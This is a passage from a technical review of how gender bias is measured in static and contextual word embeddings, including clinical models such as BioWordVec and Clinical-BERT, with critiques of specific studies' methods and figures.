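Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, tested whether such choices matter for occupations. They drew 20 random sets of ten jobs from a list of female-dominated occupations and 20 from a list of male-dominated ones, then calculated bias scores for them with different templates. If two templates measure the same thing, the sets that score high with one should also score high with the other. The table shows some of the correlations for templates that are supposed to add no meaning:

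| Pair of templates | Using the sentence marker | Using the word's own pieces |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the …" and "That is the …" | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| "This is the …" and "The … is a person" | −0.33 | 0.83 |
| "There is the …" and "The … is there" | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| "There is the …" and "The … is here" | −0.17 | 0.06 |

When the embedding came from the sentence marker, scores from "There is the nurse" barely predicted scores from "The nurse is there", even though the two sentences contain the same words. Using the word's own pieces gave much more stable results, though some pairs of templates still gave inconsistent scores. Scores from the first piece and from the average of all pieces had a correlation of 0.92, while scores from the sentence marker had almost no correlation with either.

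These correlations probably show more disagreement than a comparison of two very different models would. All the job sets came from the same two lists, so their true levels of bias may have been similar, and small errors could easily change their order. But published differences between models are often small too, and changing the template could reverse them.

Delobelle and colleagues also compared whole measures across five language models. SEAT and Tan and Celis's version of it, which both use vectors, had a correlation of 0.81. The log probability bias score, which uses predictions, had correlations of −0.38 and −0.49 with them, so models that scored as more biased on the vector measures tended to score as less biased on the prediction measure. With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the negative values are not firm evidence that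 the two kinds of measure rank models in opposite orders, but they are reason enough not to assume that the measures agree.

In the same comparison, the models also predicted people's professions from biographies. The gap between men and women in this task correlated at −0.74 with SEAT and −0.80 with the version by Tan and Celis. Delobelle and colleagues call the negative sign expected because the task measure rises with bias. But SEAT also rises with bias, so this does not explain the negative sign. This weakens their recommendation of the Tan and Celis measure, which relies partly on the correlation, but does not affect their advice to test the finished task as well.

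### Recovering a known bias

To find out which of two disagreeing measures is wrong, a researcher needs models whose bias is known in advance. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, created 330 such models by training BERT further on artificial sentences. They gave each of 258 occupations a probability of appearing with a male pronoun, for instance 60% for "nurse", and inserted each occupation into 30 sentence templates, as in "the nurse enjoyed his lunch". During training, BERT had to predict the hidden pronoun.

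In some models, the probabilities for most jobs leaned towards the same gender, while in others they varied widely from job to job. The researchers then used new templates to check that each model had learned its probabilities, and kept only the models whose pronoun predictions matched them well.

Finally, they calculated bias scores from the vectors and compared them with the probabilities in the training text. WEAT's association score for each word explained about 40% of the variation on average, but this varied widely between models. Direct bias explained about 10%, and a score that averages cosines with both genders explained almost none. Even the best score therefore left more than half of the variation unexplained on average, although the models' predictions showed the bias.

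Schröder and colleagues attribute the poor result for direct bias to principal component analysis. When direct bias did about as well as the WEAT score, its gender direction was on average 11 degrees from the average male–female difference, compared with 18 degrees when it did much worse. They also trained five models on each set of probabilities, and direct bias varied about twice as much between those models as the WEAT score did. They recommend using the average difference as the gender direction, which is the basis of their own measure, SAME.

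Another likely reason is that direct bias discards the sign. Suppose three jobs with male shares of 20%, 50% and 80% have leans of −0.02, 0 and 0.02, but a component common to all vectors shifts each lean by 0.05. The signed scores become 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, which still rank the jobs correctly by male share. But direct bias treats these scores as absolute values, so the evenly split job looks more biased than the job that is 20% male. Crowded vectors make such shifts more likely, so direct bias is a particularly risky measure for BERT unless the vectors are centred first.

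The experiment has limits. BERT learned the probabilities from short, similar sentences in which only the pronoun was hidden, so it may have stored them differently from associations it learns from ordinary text. The result also concerns only the ranking of jobs within one model, which is easier than comparing the overall bias of two models.

Schröder and colleagues call a score "comparable" if its highest and lowest possible values are the same in every embedding. Direct bias, which runs from 0 to 1, and the WEAT effect size, which runs from −2 to 2, both meet this condition. The WEAT word score does not, because its maximum depends on how far apart the male and female words lie. A fixed range is necessary for comparing scores across models, but it is not sufficient. Direct bias has the same range in word2vec and ELMo, yet random vectors would score 0.046 in word2vec and 0.025 in ELMo.

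The WEAT effect size can also fall when a stereotype becomes stronger. If two male jobs each score 0.10 and two female jobs each score −0.10, the effect size is 2. If one of the female jobs moves to −0.50, the gap between the group means doubles, but the standard deviation more than doubles, so the effect size falls to 1.63. Schröder and colleagues report a larger drop in BERT, from 1.73 to −0.09, when "sociologist" is replaced with the more strongly female "nurse". This cannot be right as described, because putting a more female word in the female group can only widen the gap between the group means, which cannot make the effect size negative.

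### Checks for a fair comparison

No single correction makes scores from two models comparable, but a study can rule out most of the explanations that have nothing to do with gender:

1. Use the same occupations, gendered words and formula for both models, and calculate both scores anew instead of taking one from an earlier paper.
2. For a contextual model, average each word over many natural sentences that do not reveal the person's gender, and use the word's own pieces rather than the sentence marker.
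3. Choose the layer in advance and report the others too. If the ranking of the models changes with the layer or the template, the comparison has no clear result.
4. Standardise the vectors of both models, and report the scores with and without this step.
5. Score a large set of unrelated words in each space to find the actual chance level.
6. Score words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "nephew". If a test barely detects gender in these words, a low score for occupations means little.
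7. Repeat the test with random subsets of the occupations to see how much the result depends on particular words.
8. To attribute a difference to the type of embedding, train both models on the same text.

The fifth and sixth checks also provide a common scale, because they show where an occupation score lies between the scores of words unrelated to gender and words that are gendered by definition. Suppose unrelated words score 0.05 in a static embedding, occupations 0.08 and definitional words 0.30. The occupations are 12% of the way from the unrelated words to the definitional ones. If the scores in a contextual model are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07, the occupations are 20% of the way. The contextual model has lower direct bias, but its occupations are more gendered relative to how strongly it represents gender.

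## Comparing a static and a contextual model on clinical terms

Sogancioglu and colleagues extended the comparison of static and contextual embeddings from occupations to medical terms. They calculated direct bias for mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits in BioWordVec, a static embedding, and Clinical-BERT, a contextual one. They concluded that BioWordVec is more biased in all three categories, and said this agreed with the ELMo results of Basta and colleagues. But the two reported scores for sexually transmitted diseases are equal, and BioWordVec's vectors have far fewer dimensions, which raises its scores for reasons unrelated to gender. After a rough correction for this difference, BioWordVec is clearly more biased only for mental disorders.

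### From job titles to diagnoses

The researchers collected their terms from the web. The 221 mental disorders come from the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association. Of the 639 personality traits, 236 are positive, such as "accessible", 111 are neutral and 292 are negative, such as "abrasive". The paper gives a total of 15 sexually transmitted diseases, but its subtypes (eight bacterial, one fungal, six viral and three parasitic) add up to 18.

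Direct bias is meant for words that should be gender-neutral, such as occupations, but some disease names should not be. Among the mental disorders, BioWordVec's highest score was for dyspareunia, or pain during sex, which doctors diagnose mostly in women. An embedding that reflected medical facts perfectly would still score above zero, so a lower score isn't always better.

BioWordVec has vectors only for single words, so the program averages the vectors for "bipolar" and "disorder" to score "bipolar disorder". Clinical-BERT needs sentences, so the researchers wrote simple ones for the gendered words, such as "He is a father" and "She is a mother". They put each medical term into a template without pronouns. The template for mental disorders began "X is a type of mental health disorder" and added that X is on a list of diagnosis codes. The template for personality traits was shorter.

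Each term therefore has one sentence and one vector. Basta and colleagues said ELMo's low score was probably due to variation between sentences, but that cannot explain Clinical-BERT's low score. The template also affects every vector in its category, so if the words "mental health disorder" push a vector slightly towards the female side, they may shift the vectors for all 221 disorders. The paper does not specify which of Clinical-BERT's layers the vectors came from, or how the researchers combined the pieces of a split word, although BERT is likely to split many disease names.

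### Whether the two models learned from the same text

Sogancioglu and colleagues consider the two models comparable because both were trained on all the clinical notes in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) report in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* that it covers 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns. The adults had a median age of 65.8, and diseases of the circulatory system were the main diagnosis in 36.6% of their stays. Sogancioglu and colleagues counted 44% of all patients as female. The notes are mostly about seriously ill older people, few of whom were in hospital mainly because of a mental disorder.

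Both models also learned from a lot of other text. For BioWordVec, Sogancioglu and colleagues cite Chen, Peng and Lu (2018), who combined the hospital notes with PubMed articles in *BioSentVec*. PubMed supplied 4.35 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the notes 0.54 billion, or 11% of the total. *BioSentVec* describes vectors for whole sentences, but Chen, Peng and Lu also offer word vectors from the same two sources. The original BioWordVec contains no hospital notes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained it on PubMed and a standard list of medical subject headings in *BioWordVec, improving biomedical word embeddings with subword information and MeSH*.

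In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019), Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues created Clinical-BERT by training an existing model further on about two million MIMIC-III notes. One version started from the smaller BERT model, trained on Wikipedia and books, and another from BioBERT, trained on biomedical articles. *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of bias in MIMIC-III, names the same two starting points for the clinical BERT models available at the time. The last stage of training used only hospital notes in both versions, whereas notes made up at most a ninth of BioWordVec's training text.

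The training texts therefore overlap only partly. This could affect the scores, because research articles usually describe groups of patients, while a hospital note describes one person and often uses "he" or "she". A follow-up later the same year, *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (Sogancioglu and Kaya, 2022), describes BioWordVec as trained on PubMed and does not mention hospital notes. If the first study used that version, the two models may have had no hospital notes in common.

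The training methods differ too. BioWordVec uses fastText, which builds a word's vector from the vectors of short letter sequences within it. This helps with rare medical words, but it also gives similar vectors to words with similar spellings. The nearest neighbours of "deltaproteobacteria", for example, include "betaproteobacteria" and "zetaproteobacteria". Part of a disease name's gender lean may therefore come from words spelled like it. A difference in direct bias between BioWordVec and Clinical-BERT could come from the training text, this method or the use of context, and the study cannot separate them.

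### The scores and the chance level

The chance level, or the score of random vectors, depends on the number of dimensions in each model. BioWordVec's word vectors have 200 dimensions, both in the original version and in the one with hospital notes. Clinical-BERT has 768, like the BERT model it started from, because further training changes the numbers in a vector but not how many there are. The formula √(2/(πd)) then gives a chance level of 0.056 for BioWordVec and 0.029 for Clinical-BERT:

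| Category | BioWordVec | Clinical-BERT | BioWordVec divided by chance | Clinical-BERT divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Sexually transmitted diseases | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Personality traits | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

BioWordVec's lead on mental disorders shrinks but remains after the correction. For sexually transmitted diseases, the order reverses, and for personality traits the two models are too close to rank from scores rounded to two decimals. Across the three categories, Sogancioglu and colleagues report averages of 0.06 for BioWordVec and 0.03 for Clinical-BERT, almost exactly the two chance levels.

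The result for sexually transmitted diseases is also uncertain because the list is short. With 15 random vectors, the average would typically differ from the chance level by about 0.011 in BioWordVec and 0.006 in Clinical-BERT. BioWordVec's 0.04 is compatible with chance, and Clinical-BERT's 0.04 is above the chance level by only about twice the typical difference. Even if the unrounded scores differed slightly, that difference would mean little.

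The 221 mental disorder terms are not independent, because many share the word "disorder". If they were independent, a score of 0.08 would be far above chance. Suppose the vector for "disorder" has a cosine of 0.12 with the gender direction, and the vector for the other word in the name is at right angles to both. If both word vectors have length 1, their average has a cosine of 0.12/√2, or about 0.085, with the gender direction. Every such name would then appear gendered because of one shared word. The score for "disorder" alone would show whether this happened.

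Two of BioWordVec's three scores are below the chance level, so its vectors are evidently not spread as evenly as the formula assumes. In Clinical-BERT, the shared templates probably crowd the vectors further. Scoring unrelated medical terms, such as "catheter" and "kidney stone", in a similar template would have given a better baseline, but the study did not do this.

For mental disorders, the scores of 0.08 and 0.03 happen to match those for occupations in word2vec and ELMo. The second study still adds little support to the first on this point, because the contextual model also has the lower chance level in both comparisons.

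Sogancioglu and colleagues suggest another reason for BioWordVec's high score on mental disorders. If people use "autistic" as an insult for certain groups, a static embedding combines that use with the medical one, whereas a contextual model can separate them. This explanation is possible, but they did not test it, and such insults are probably rare in research articles and hospital notes.

### Accurate and conflicting bias

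Because some diseases are more common in one gender, Sogancioglu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. They call a bias accurate if a disease leans towards the gender in which it is more common according to the medical literature. Their example is breast cancer, with about 280,000 predicted cases in women and 2,000 in men in the United States in 2021. They call a bias conflicting if the literature does not support the lean. A disease that is equally common in both genders should therefore have no lean.

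They list five mental disorders whose scores do not agree with the evidence they cite. Positive scores mean a female lean and negative ones a male lean. The last two columns divide each score by the standard deviation of a random cosine, which is 0.071 in BioWordVec and 0.036 in Clinical-BERT:

| Disorder | More common in, according to the study | BioWordVec | Clinical-BERT | BioWordVec, standard deviations | Clinical-BERT, standard deviations |
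|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Women | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | Men | 0.19 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Neither | 0.15 | 0.09 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Bipolar disorder | Neither | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Schizophrenia | Neither | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The scores for depression and antisocial personality disorder conflict most clearly with the evidence because they lean in the opposite direction. But depression leans clearly male only in Clinical-BERT. Its score in BioWordVec is −0.01, which is practically zero, so the statement that both embeddings associate depression with men is too strong. The scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are well within the range of random vectors in both models.

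BioWordVec has the larger raw score for every disorder except depression, but when the scores are corrected to standard deviations, Clinical-BERT's lean is at least as large for all five. The researchers chose these examples because the scores were unexpected. Among 221 random vectors, about ten would be more than two standard deviations from zero, so a few striking conflicts would appear even in an embedding without gender content.

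In both models, the three names that contain "disorder" have the three highest scores. If the researchers used the full names rather than abbreviations such as "OCD", the word "disorder" may cause part of the female lean. The scores may also be shifted toward female in general, since four of the five disorders lean female even though most patients in MIMIC-III were male. The average signed score of all 221 disorders would help distinguish these explanations. If it were 0.06 in Clinical-BERT, bipolar disorder would be typical of the list, and only depression would stand out.

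The category scores cannot show how much of the bias is accurate. Sogancioglu and colleagues would count a female lean for sexually transmitted diseases as accurate, because they cite evidence that women are more susceptible to infection. But direct bias uses absolute values, so the score of 0.04 for these diseases could come from female leans, male leans or a mixture.

### Where the discussion contradicts the table

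In their discussion, Sogancioglu and colleagues write that depression is closer to females, although it leans male in their table for both models. The discussion refers to a different test, in which Clinical-BERT filled in a hidden word for the patient's gender in four sentences, none of which mentions depression. One is about a patient who left a suicide note, and the researchers report that a woman was the more likely answer. Another is about an overdose of tricyclics, a group of antidepressants, and the model gave "male" a probability of 0.70.

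These probabilities are weak evidence about the illnesses themselves. A sentence about a highly introverted patient begins in almost the same way as the one about the overdose, with an age followed by the hidden gender, and Clinical-BERT assigned "male" a probability of 0.69. The model may tend to assign "male" a high probability in that position regardless of the condition described. Kurita and colleagues developed their log probability bias score to correct for such tendencies, but the clinical study used the raw probabilities as illustrations.

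The study is also inconsistent about which figures it treats as accurate. In the background section, the researchers attribute women's higher rate of mental illness diagnoses to social and statistical bias, so they would count a female lean as conflicting with the facts. In the table, however, they treat women's higher rate of depression as medical evidence and count a male lean as conflicting with it. By the background section's reasoning, Clinical-BERT's male lean would also be wrong, because only a neutral score would be right.

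A third claim in the discussion is that men in MIMIC-III received mental disorder diagnoses more often than women. Men made up 56% of the patients, so they would have received more of these diagnoses even if both genders had the same rate. The database contains diagnosis codes and gender for every patient, so the researchers could have compared each disorder's lean with the more relevant figure, the share of women among the hospital's patients with that diagnosis. This would have resembled the workforce comparisons for occupations and shown whether the male lean of depression came from the patients in the notes, though not whether it came from the other training text.

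### Whether a conflicting bias affects a diagnosis

Sogancioglu and colleagues expected accurate biases to help a program classify diseases and conflicting ones to hinder it. In a follow-up, Sogancioglu and Kaya tested embeddings on a related task, recognising depression from MIMIC-III notes. They first calculated direct bias for related terms, such as "depressed", "anxiety" and "falling asleep", and added two general-purpose models, word2vec and the ordinary BERT, to the comparison. These two leaned female, while BioWordVec and Clinical-BERT leaned male.

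They then trained classifiers on 360 notes, half of them about patients with depression, with equal numbers of women and men. To test the classifiers, they copied 312 other notes and swapped the pronouns in the copies. A fair classifier should classify both versions the same way, but the classifiers trained on the original notes gave different results for 10 to 30 of the 312 pairs.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers removed gendered pronouns from the training notes, or replaced them with neutral ones, so that the classifier could not learn a link between gender and depression from them. The table shows how evenly it then missed depression in female and male versions of the test notes. A ratio of 1 means equal miss rates, and 0.5 means that one gender's rate was half the other's. The last column is for classifiers trained on both the original notes and gender-swapped copies:

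| Embedding | Direct bias and lean | Chance level | Ratio of miss rates, pronouns neutralised | Ratio of miss rates, swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioWordVec | 0.09, male | 0.056 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Clinical-BERT | 0.04, male | 0.029 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| word2vec | 0.04, female | 0.046 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| BERT | 0.02, female | 0.029 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

With neutralised pronouns, the classifier missed fewer cases in the gender the embedding leaned towards. With the two clinical embeddings, it was therefore more likely to miss depression in the same note if the note said "she". This is some evidence that a conflicting bias could harm women. But the gap was largest with word2vec, whose female lean counts as accurate. With that embedding, the classifier missed depression more often in the male versions of notes. Evidently, an accurate bias can also lead to unequal treatment of patients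 with the same symptoms.

Direct bias did not predict the size of the gap. BioWordVec had the highest bias score but a smaller gap than word2vec, whose score was below chance level. The gaps also depended on the classifier. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, word2vec's ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.88. Adding swapped copies to the training data brought the ratio to 0.97 for all four embeddings in the table without a clear loss of accuracy, so biased vectors did not necessarily lead to biased decisions.

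Sogancioglu and Kaya state that scores from contextual and static embeddings cannot be directly compared, a more cautious position than the first study's. They still conclude that the contextual models have lower scores, although Clinical-BERT and word2vec both score 0.04. The results also depend on the word list. The single word "depression" had almost no lean in BioWordVec in the first study, but the list of related terms has the highest score in the second.

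### Who decides which prevalence figures are true

To classify a bias as accurate, a researcher needs to know how common the disease is in women and men. World Health Organization figures reported by Business Standard put the rate of depression at 6.9% in women and 4.6% in men. But these figures depend on who reports symptoms and which symptoms count. *The Experience of Symptoms of Depression in Men vs Women* raises the possibility that depressed men have symptoms outside the usual diagnostic criteria, and examines whether the gender difference disappears when a survey includes those symptoms.

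Doctors may also recognise depression more easily in women. *Women are far more likely than men to have their depression diagnosed*, a summary of research in US primary care, reports that women with symptoms were 72% more likely than men with symptoms to be diagnosed. Part of this difference probably arose because the women tended to have more symptoms and visit their doctor more often. *Validation of a gender-specific binary depression screening version (GIDS-15)* describes a programme on the Swedish island of Gotland that trained doctors to diagnose and treat depression. Suicide rates then fell among women but hardly changed among men, which is consistent with doctors still missing depression in men.

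There is experimental evidence of gender bias in the diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder. In *Gender bias of antisocial and borderline personality disorders among psychiatrists*, Özel, Karakaya and colleagues (2024) gave 250 psychiatrists and trainees, most of them in Turkey, the same case description with the patient's gender chosen at random. Participants misdiagnosed the female patient in 30.0% of cases and the male patient in 7.7%. Nearly all the errors with the female patient were diagnoses of borderline personality disorder.

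If 100 women and 100 men had this disorder, error rates like these would leave about 70 women and 92 men with the correct diagnosis, so the disorder would seem about 1.3 times as common in men. Real diagnoses rely on more than a short description and a choice of four answers, so the figure may differ in practice. The experiment shows that a count of diagnoses can partly reflect the same stereotype that a researcher wants to find in an embedding, but it doesn't show that the whole gender difference comes from misdiagnosis.

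Household surveys avoid part of this problem because interviewers ask everyone the same questions, whether or not they have seen a doctor. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, the surveys also suggest a different sex ratio from the clinical study. Stein, Ruscio and colleagues (2025), in *Obsessive-compulsive disorder in the World Mental Health surveys*, analysed interviews with 26,136 adults in ten countries and found that women had 1.3 times the odds of developing the disorder. *Assessment of the Prevalence and Types of Mental Compulsions* cites a review of 34 studies in which 1.5% of women and 1.0% of men had it at some point in their lives. By these figures, the female lean in both embeddings is in the right direction, although Sogancioglu and colleagues classify it as conflicting.

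The surveys by Stein and colleagues also show how much medical records can miss. Only 19.8% of people with the disorder in the past year had received any mental health treatment in that time. Hospital notes cover an even narrower group, because they include a disorder only if the patient comes to hospital and someone writes it down.

Sogancioglu and colleagues suggest using statistics or medical experts to decide whether a bias is accurate, but acknowledge that both can be biased. The right reference also depends on what the program is for. Diagnosis rates are suitable for a program that predicts what doctors will write in a record, but they could lead a program meant to find undiagnosed illness to overlook the patients doctors already miss, such as women with antisocial personality disorder.

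## Other tests of gender bias in medical language models

Besides measuring direct bias, researchers have tested medical language models for gender bias by letting them guess a patient's gender, comparing groups of diseases with a version of WEAT, measuring how well programs predict illness in women and men, and giving chat models the same case twice with only the gender changed. The first two methods come from the tests on occupations. The last resembles experiments on doctors and comes closest to measuring effects on patients, but its results vary widely. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) presented three chat models with a 25-year-old who had a constant headache and blurred vision. One model sent the man to the emergency room in 97% of its answers and the woman in 7%. By contrast, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*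 (Rickman, 2025) compared summaries of care records and found no significant gender difference on any measure for one of the models.

### Guessing the patient's gender

The researchers behind *Hurtful Words* applied the log probability bias score, which Kurita and colleagues had used for occupations, to hospital notes. They started from SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific articles, and trained it further on the notes in MIMIC-III. They then wrote sentences in the style of those notes, such as "this is a 45 yo … with a hx of schizophrenia" (a 45-year-old with a history of schizophrenia), and let both models fill in the patient's gender. In the table, positive scores mean that the topic makes a male word more likely, and an asterisk marks a significant difference between male and female words:

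| Topic | SciBERT | After training on hospital notes | Share of men among patients with this topic in their notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | −0.11 | 0.54* | 57.4% |
| Heart disease | −0.13* | 0.62* | 58.7% |
| Diabetes | −0.15 | 1.07* | 56.3% |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 0.04 | 0.72* | 51.9% |
| Painkillers | −0.83 | −0.18 | 56.9% |
| HIV | −0.19 | 1.86* | 64.6% |
| Hypertension | −0.02 | 0.84* | 55.8% |
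| Mental illness | −0.25* | 0.35* | 48.4% |

After the further training, the number of significant topics rose from two, both leaning female, to seven, all leaning male. These counts depend partly on how many sentences the researchers wrote for each topic. SciBERT's largest difference, for painkillers, was not significant with 480 sentences, while a much smaller difference for heart disease was significant with 18,000. Many of the sentences differ only in the patient's age or an abbreviation, so they are not independent evidence. The change of direction is more informative than the counts. Seven of the eight topics leaned female in SciBERT, and seven leaned male after the further training.

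The researchers conclude that the model learned the gender balance of the notes, in which most of these topics are more common among men. But the score already corrects for a general preference for male words. About 56% of the hospital's patients were men, so a topic with the same share of men should score close to zero. Diabetes, at 56.3%, scores 1.07, which means it almost triples the odds of a male word. For HIV, the share of men implies a score of about 0.36, but the actual score is 1.86. For mental illness, where women are a slight majority, the share implies about −0.3, but the model favors male words. Either the model exaggerates the pattern in the notes, or its prior probability for female words is unusually high, as may also have happened in the tests by Kurita and colleagues.

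Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 case descriptions in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. They left the sex out and asked four chat models to choose "male" or "female". At a medium randomness setting, GPT-4o mini chose "female" in 70% of its answers, DeepSeek in 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 36%. All four always chose "female" for psychiatry and "male" for cardiology. However, the 50 cases cover 44 specialties, so a 100% result for one specialty may come from ten answers to one or two cases.

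When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o mini always did, Claude and Gemini did in at least 80% of cases, and DeepSeek did in 58%. The forced choice therefore shows which sex a model associates with a case, but most of these models would not usually guess if they could abstain.

A model also has to assign a gender when it writes about a fictional patient. Sorich (2026) evaluated 36,000 case descriptions written by two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found that the descriptions frequently repeated gender and racial stereotypes about common conditions. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* compares the sex ratio in artificial patient records with the expected ratio for 20 diseases, much as Caliskan and colleagues compared job words with workforce figures. For five of the seven models, the ratio differed significantly from the expected one for 17 or 18 diseases. All five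 produced the correct ratio for pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect only one sex. The two smallest models seemed less biased, mainly because they produced so many invalid records.

### Association tests for diseases

Straw and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, adapted Bolukbasi and colleagues' occupation analogies to psychiatric terms. They also measured the distances between these terms and words for different groups of people. They found significant biases in GloVe and word2vec related to gender, race, religion and other characteristics. Of the 52 papers they reviewed on language technology in mental health, only two had examined such biases in the models. Nissim and colleagues' objection to the occupation analogies may also apply to the psychiatric ones, but not to the distances.

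WEAT avoids analogies, but it can compare only two groups at a time. Gray and Wu (2025), in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, used an extension called SD-WEAT, in which SD stands for standard deviation. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration and had developed the method in an earlier study. It has four steps:

1. Put the words for all the groups into one list, for instance eight male words and eight female ones.
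2. Draw four words at random and divide them into two pairs.
3. Run WEAT with these pairs as the attribute sets and two groups of diseases as the target sets, and record the effect size.
4. Repeat the draw 100 times and calculate the standard deviation of the effect sizes.

If all the words on the list relate similarly to the two groups of diseases, the effect sizes should stay close together. If male and female words relate to them differently, the effect size varies between positive and negative, depending on which words are drawn. For example, effect sizes of 1.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.2 have a standard deviation of 0.89, while 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 have a standard deviation of 0.22. The list can include words for any number of groups, such as Black, Hispanic and White people.

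This flexibility makes the score harder to interpret. With eight words for each gender, only about one draw in seven compares two male words with two female ones. The other draws mix the genders or compare words for the same gender, so the score partly reflects differences between words such as "he" and "man". The score also doesn't show the direction of an association, so a model that linked prostate cancer to women and ovarian cancer to men could score as high as one that had both right.

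Gray and Wu tested one static embedding, GloVe, and five contextual models on several lists of diseases. They gave the models the disease names on their own, without sentences. An asterisk marks a significant score:

| Model | Training text | Almost only one sex | At least 3:1 | About equal | Finnish and Ashkenazi Jewish hereditary diseases | Black, Hispanic and White differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
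| GloVe | Web pages | 0.900* | 0.833* | 0.553 | 0.659 | 0.556 |
| BERT | Books, Wikipedia | 0.537 | 0.555* | 0.938 | 0.343 | 0.637 |
| LegalBERT | Legal texts | 0.400* | 0.200 | 0.749 | 0.348* | 0.663* |
| BioBERT | As BERT, plus PubMed | 0.727* | 0.608* | 0.558 | 0.844* | 0.868* |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 0.449* | 0.248 | 0.588 | 0.626 | 0.421 |
| BioGPT | PubMed | 0.912* | 0.596* | 0.447* | 0.647 | 0.823 |

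Gray and Wu conclude that biomedical models reflect known sex and ethnic differences in disease better than general models do. BioBERT fits this conclusion well, with significant scores on all four lists with real differences and none on the list of diseases that are about equally common in women and men. The other models fit it less well. GloVe was trained on ordinary web pages, but its scores are significant on both lists with sex differences. LegalBERT has significant scores on both ethnic lists, while BioGPT has none on either. BioGPT is also the only model with a significant score on the list of equally common diseases.

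The scores are hard to compare between models. BERT's score of 0.938 for the equally common diseases is the highest in the table but is not significant, while BioGPT's 0.447 is the lowest in that column and is significant. Each model and list therefore needs its own chance level, as with direct bias. In a control test that paired sex-specific diseases with words for ethnic groups, BERT had a significant score of 0.700, although ordinary WEAT found no significant difference between any two of the groups. The researchers suggest that BERT does not represent these terms well, but the result could also mean that SD-WEAT sometimes gives false positives.

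### When an association counts as knowledge

A link between women and ovarian cancer is correct, and a program that suggests diagnoses needs it. Gray and Wu leave it to health professionals to decide which associations are desirable for a particular use. For example, at least 99% of breast cancer patients are women, so associating the disease with women helps a program estimate how common it is, but could also lead the program to miss it in a man. A lower score is better if missing such cases is the main concern.

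An association is useful knowledge when the difference between women and men is real and relevant to the decision. SD-WEAT can miss an unwanted lean toward one gender because it only compares two groups of diseases. If Hodgkin lymphoma, meningitis, cellulitis and haemorrhoids, which are on the list of diseases about equally common in women and men, all leaned male by the same amount, the two groups would not differ and the test would detect no bias.

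### Missed illnesses and false alarms

*Hurtful Words* also includes 57 prediction tasks that use vectors from the model trained on hospital notes. In one task, a program predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. In the others, it predicted whether the patient had a condition such as pneumonia or heart failure, using either all the notes or only the first one. The program also received the patient's age and measures of how ill the patient was on admission.

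The researchers focused on recall, the share of real cases that the program finds, because a missed illness can be dangerous. Recall differed significantly between women and men in 13 of the 57 tasks, and was higher for men in eight of these and for women in five. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences in 57 tests, so some of the 13 are probably real. But a split of eight to five is weak evidence that the program generally works better for men. Differences by type of insurance were more common. Recall for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, differed significantly from recall for other groups in 33 tasks.

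False alarms show a clearer gender pattern. The share of patients without the condition whom the program wrongly flagged as having it differed significantly by gender in 20 tasks, and it was higher for women in 16 of these. *Hurtful Words* does not establish whether the vectors caused this. The researchers note that women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, and that the diagnoses used as correct answers came from the hospital's billing department, which may have made errors.

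### Removing gender from the model or the notes

The researchers then tried to remove gender from the vectors during training. They trained a second network to predict the patient's gender from the vectors, and trained BERT to make that prediction harder. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap fell from 13 to nine, but the number with a gap in false alarms stayed at 20. A new classifier could still recover gender information from the finished vectors, as Gonen and Goldberg had found with debiased static embeddings.

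Removing gender from the training notes can make gender bias worse. In the depression experiment by Sogancioglu and Kaya, neutralising the pronouns moved the ratio of miss rates, where 1 means equal rates, from 0.81 to 0.62 with Clinical-BERT and from 0.90 to 0.36 with word2vec. It also made the miss rates less even with BioWordVec and ordinary BERT. This is probably because the test notes still contained "she" and "he". A classifier trained without these words could not learn to ignore them, so the associations in the embedding had more influence. With random forests, the changes were much smaller. Gender-swapped copies probably worked better because they paired both pronouns with the same diagnosis.

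Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, aimed to improve what a model learns about women instead of hiding gender. Clinical trials included too few women for decades, but women's share has grown. The method, called TeDi-BERT, uses this trend to train a small version of BERT on summaries of clinical trials. A second network is trained to tell 2010–2013 summaries from 2016–2018 ones, and BERT is trained to prevent this, which makes its vectors for older trials more like those for newer ones. To stop BERT from giving every text the same vector, training also keeps its vectors close to those of an ordinarily trained model.

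The researchers tested the vectors on two tasks with MIMIC-III patients. One was to predict whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within 30 days. For this task, the score is the probability that the program ranks a patient with this outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The other was to predict the length of the hospital stay:

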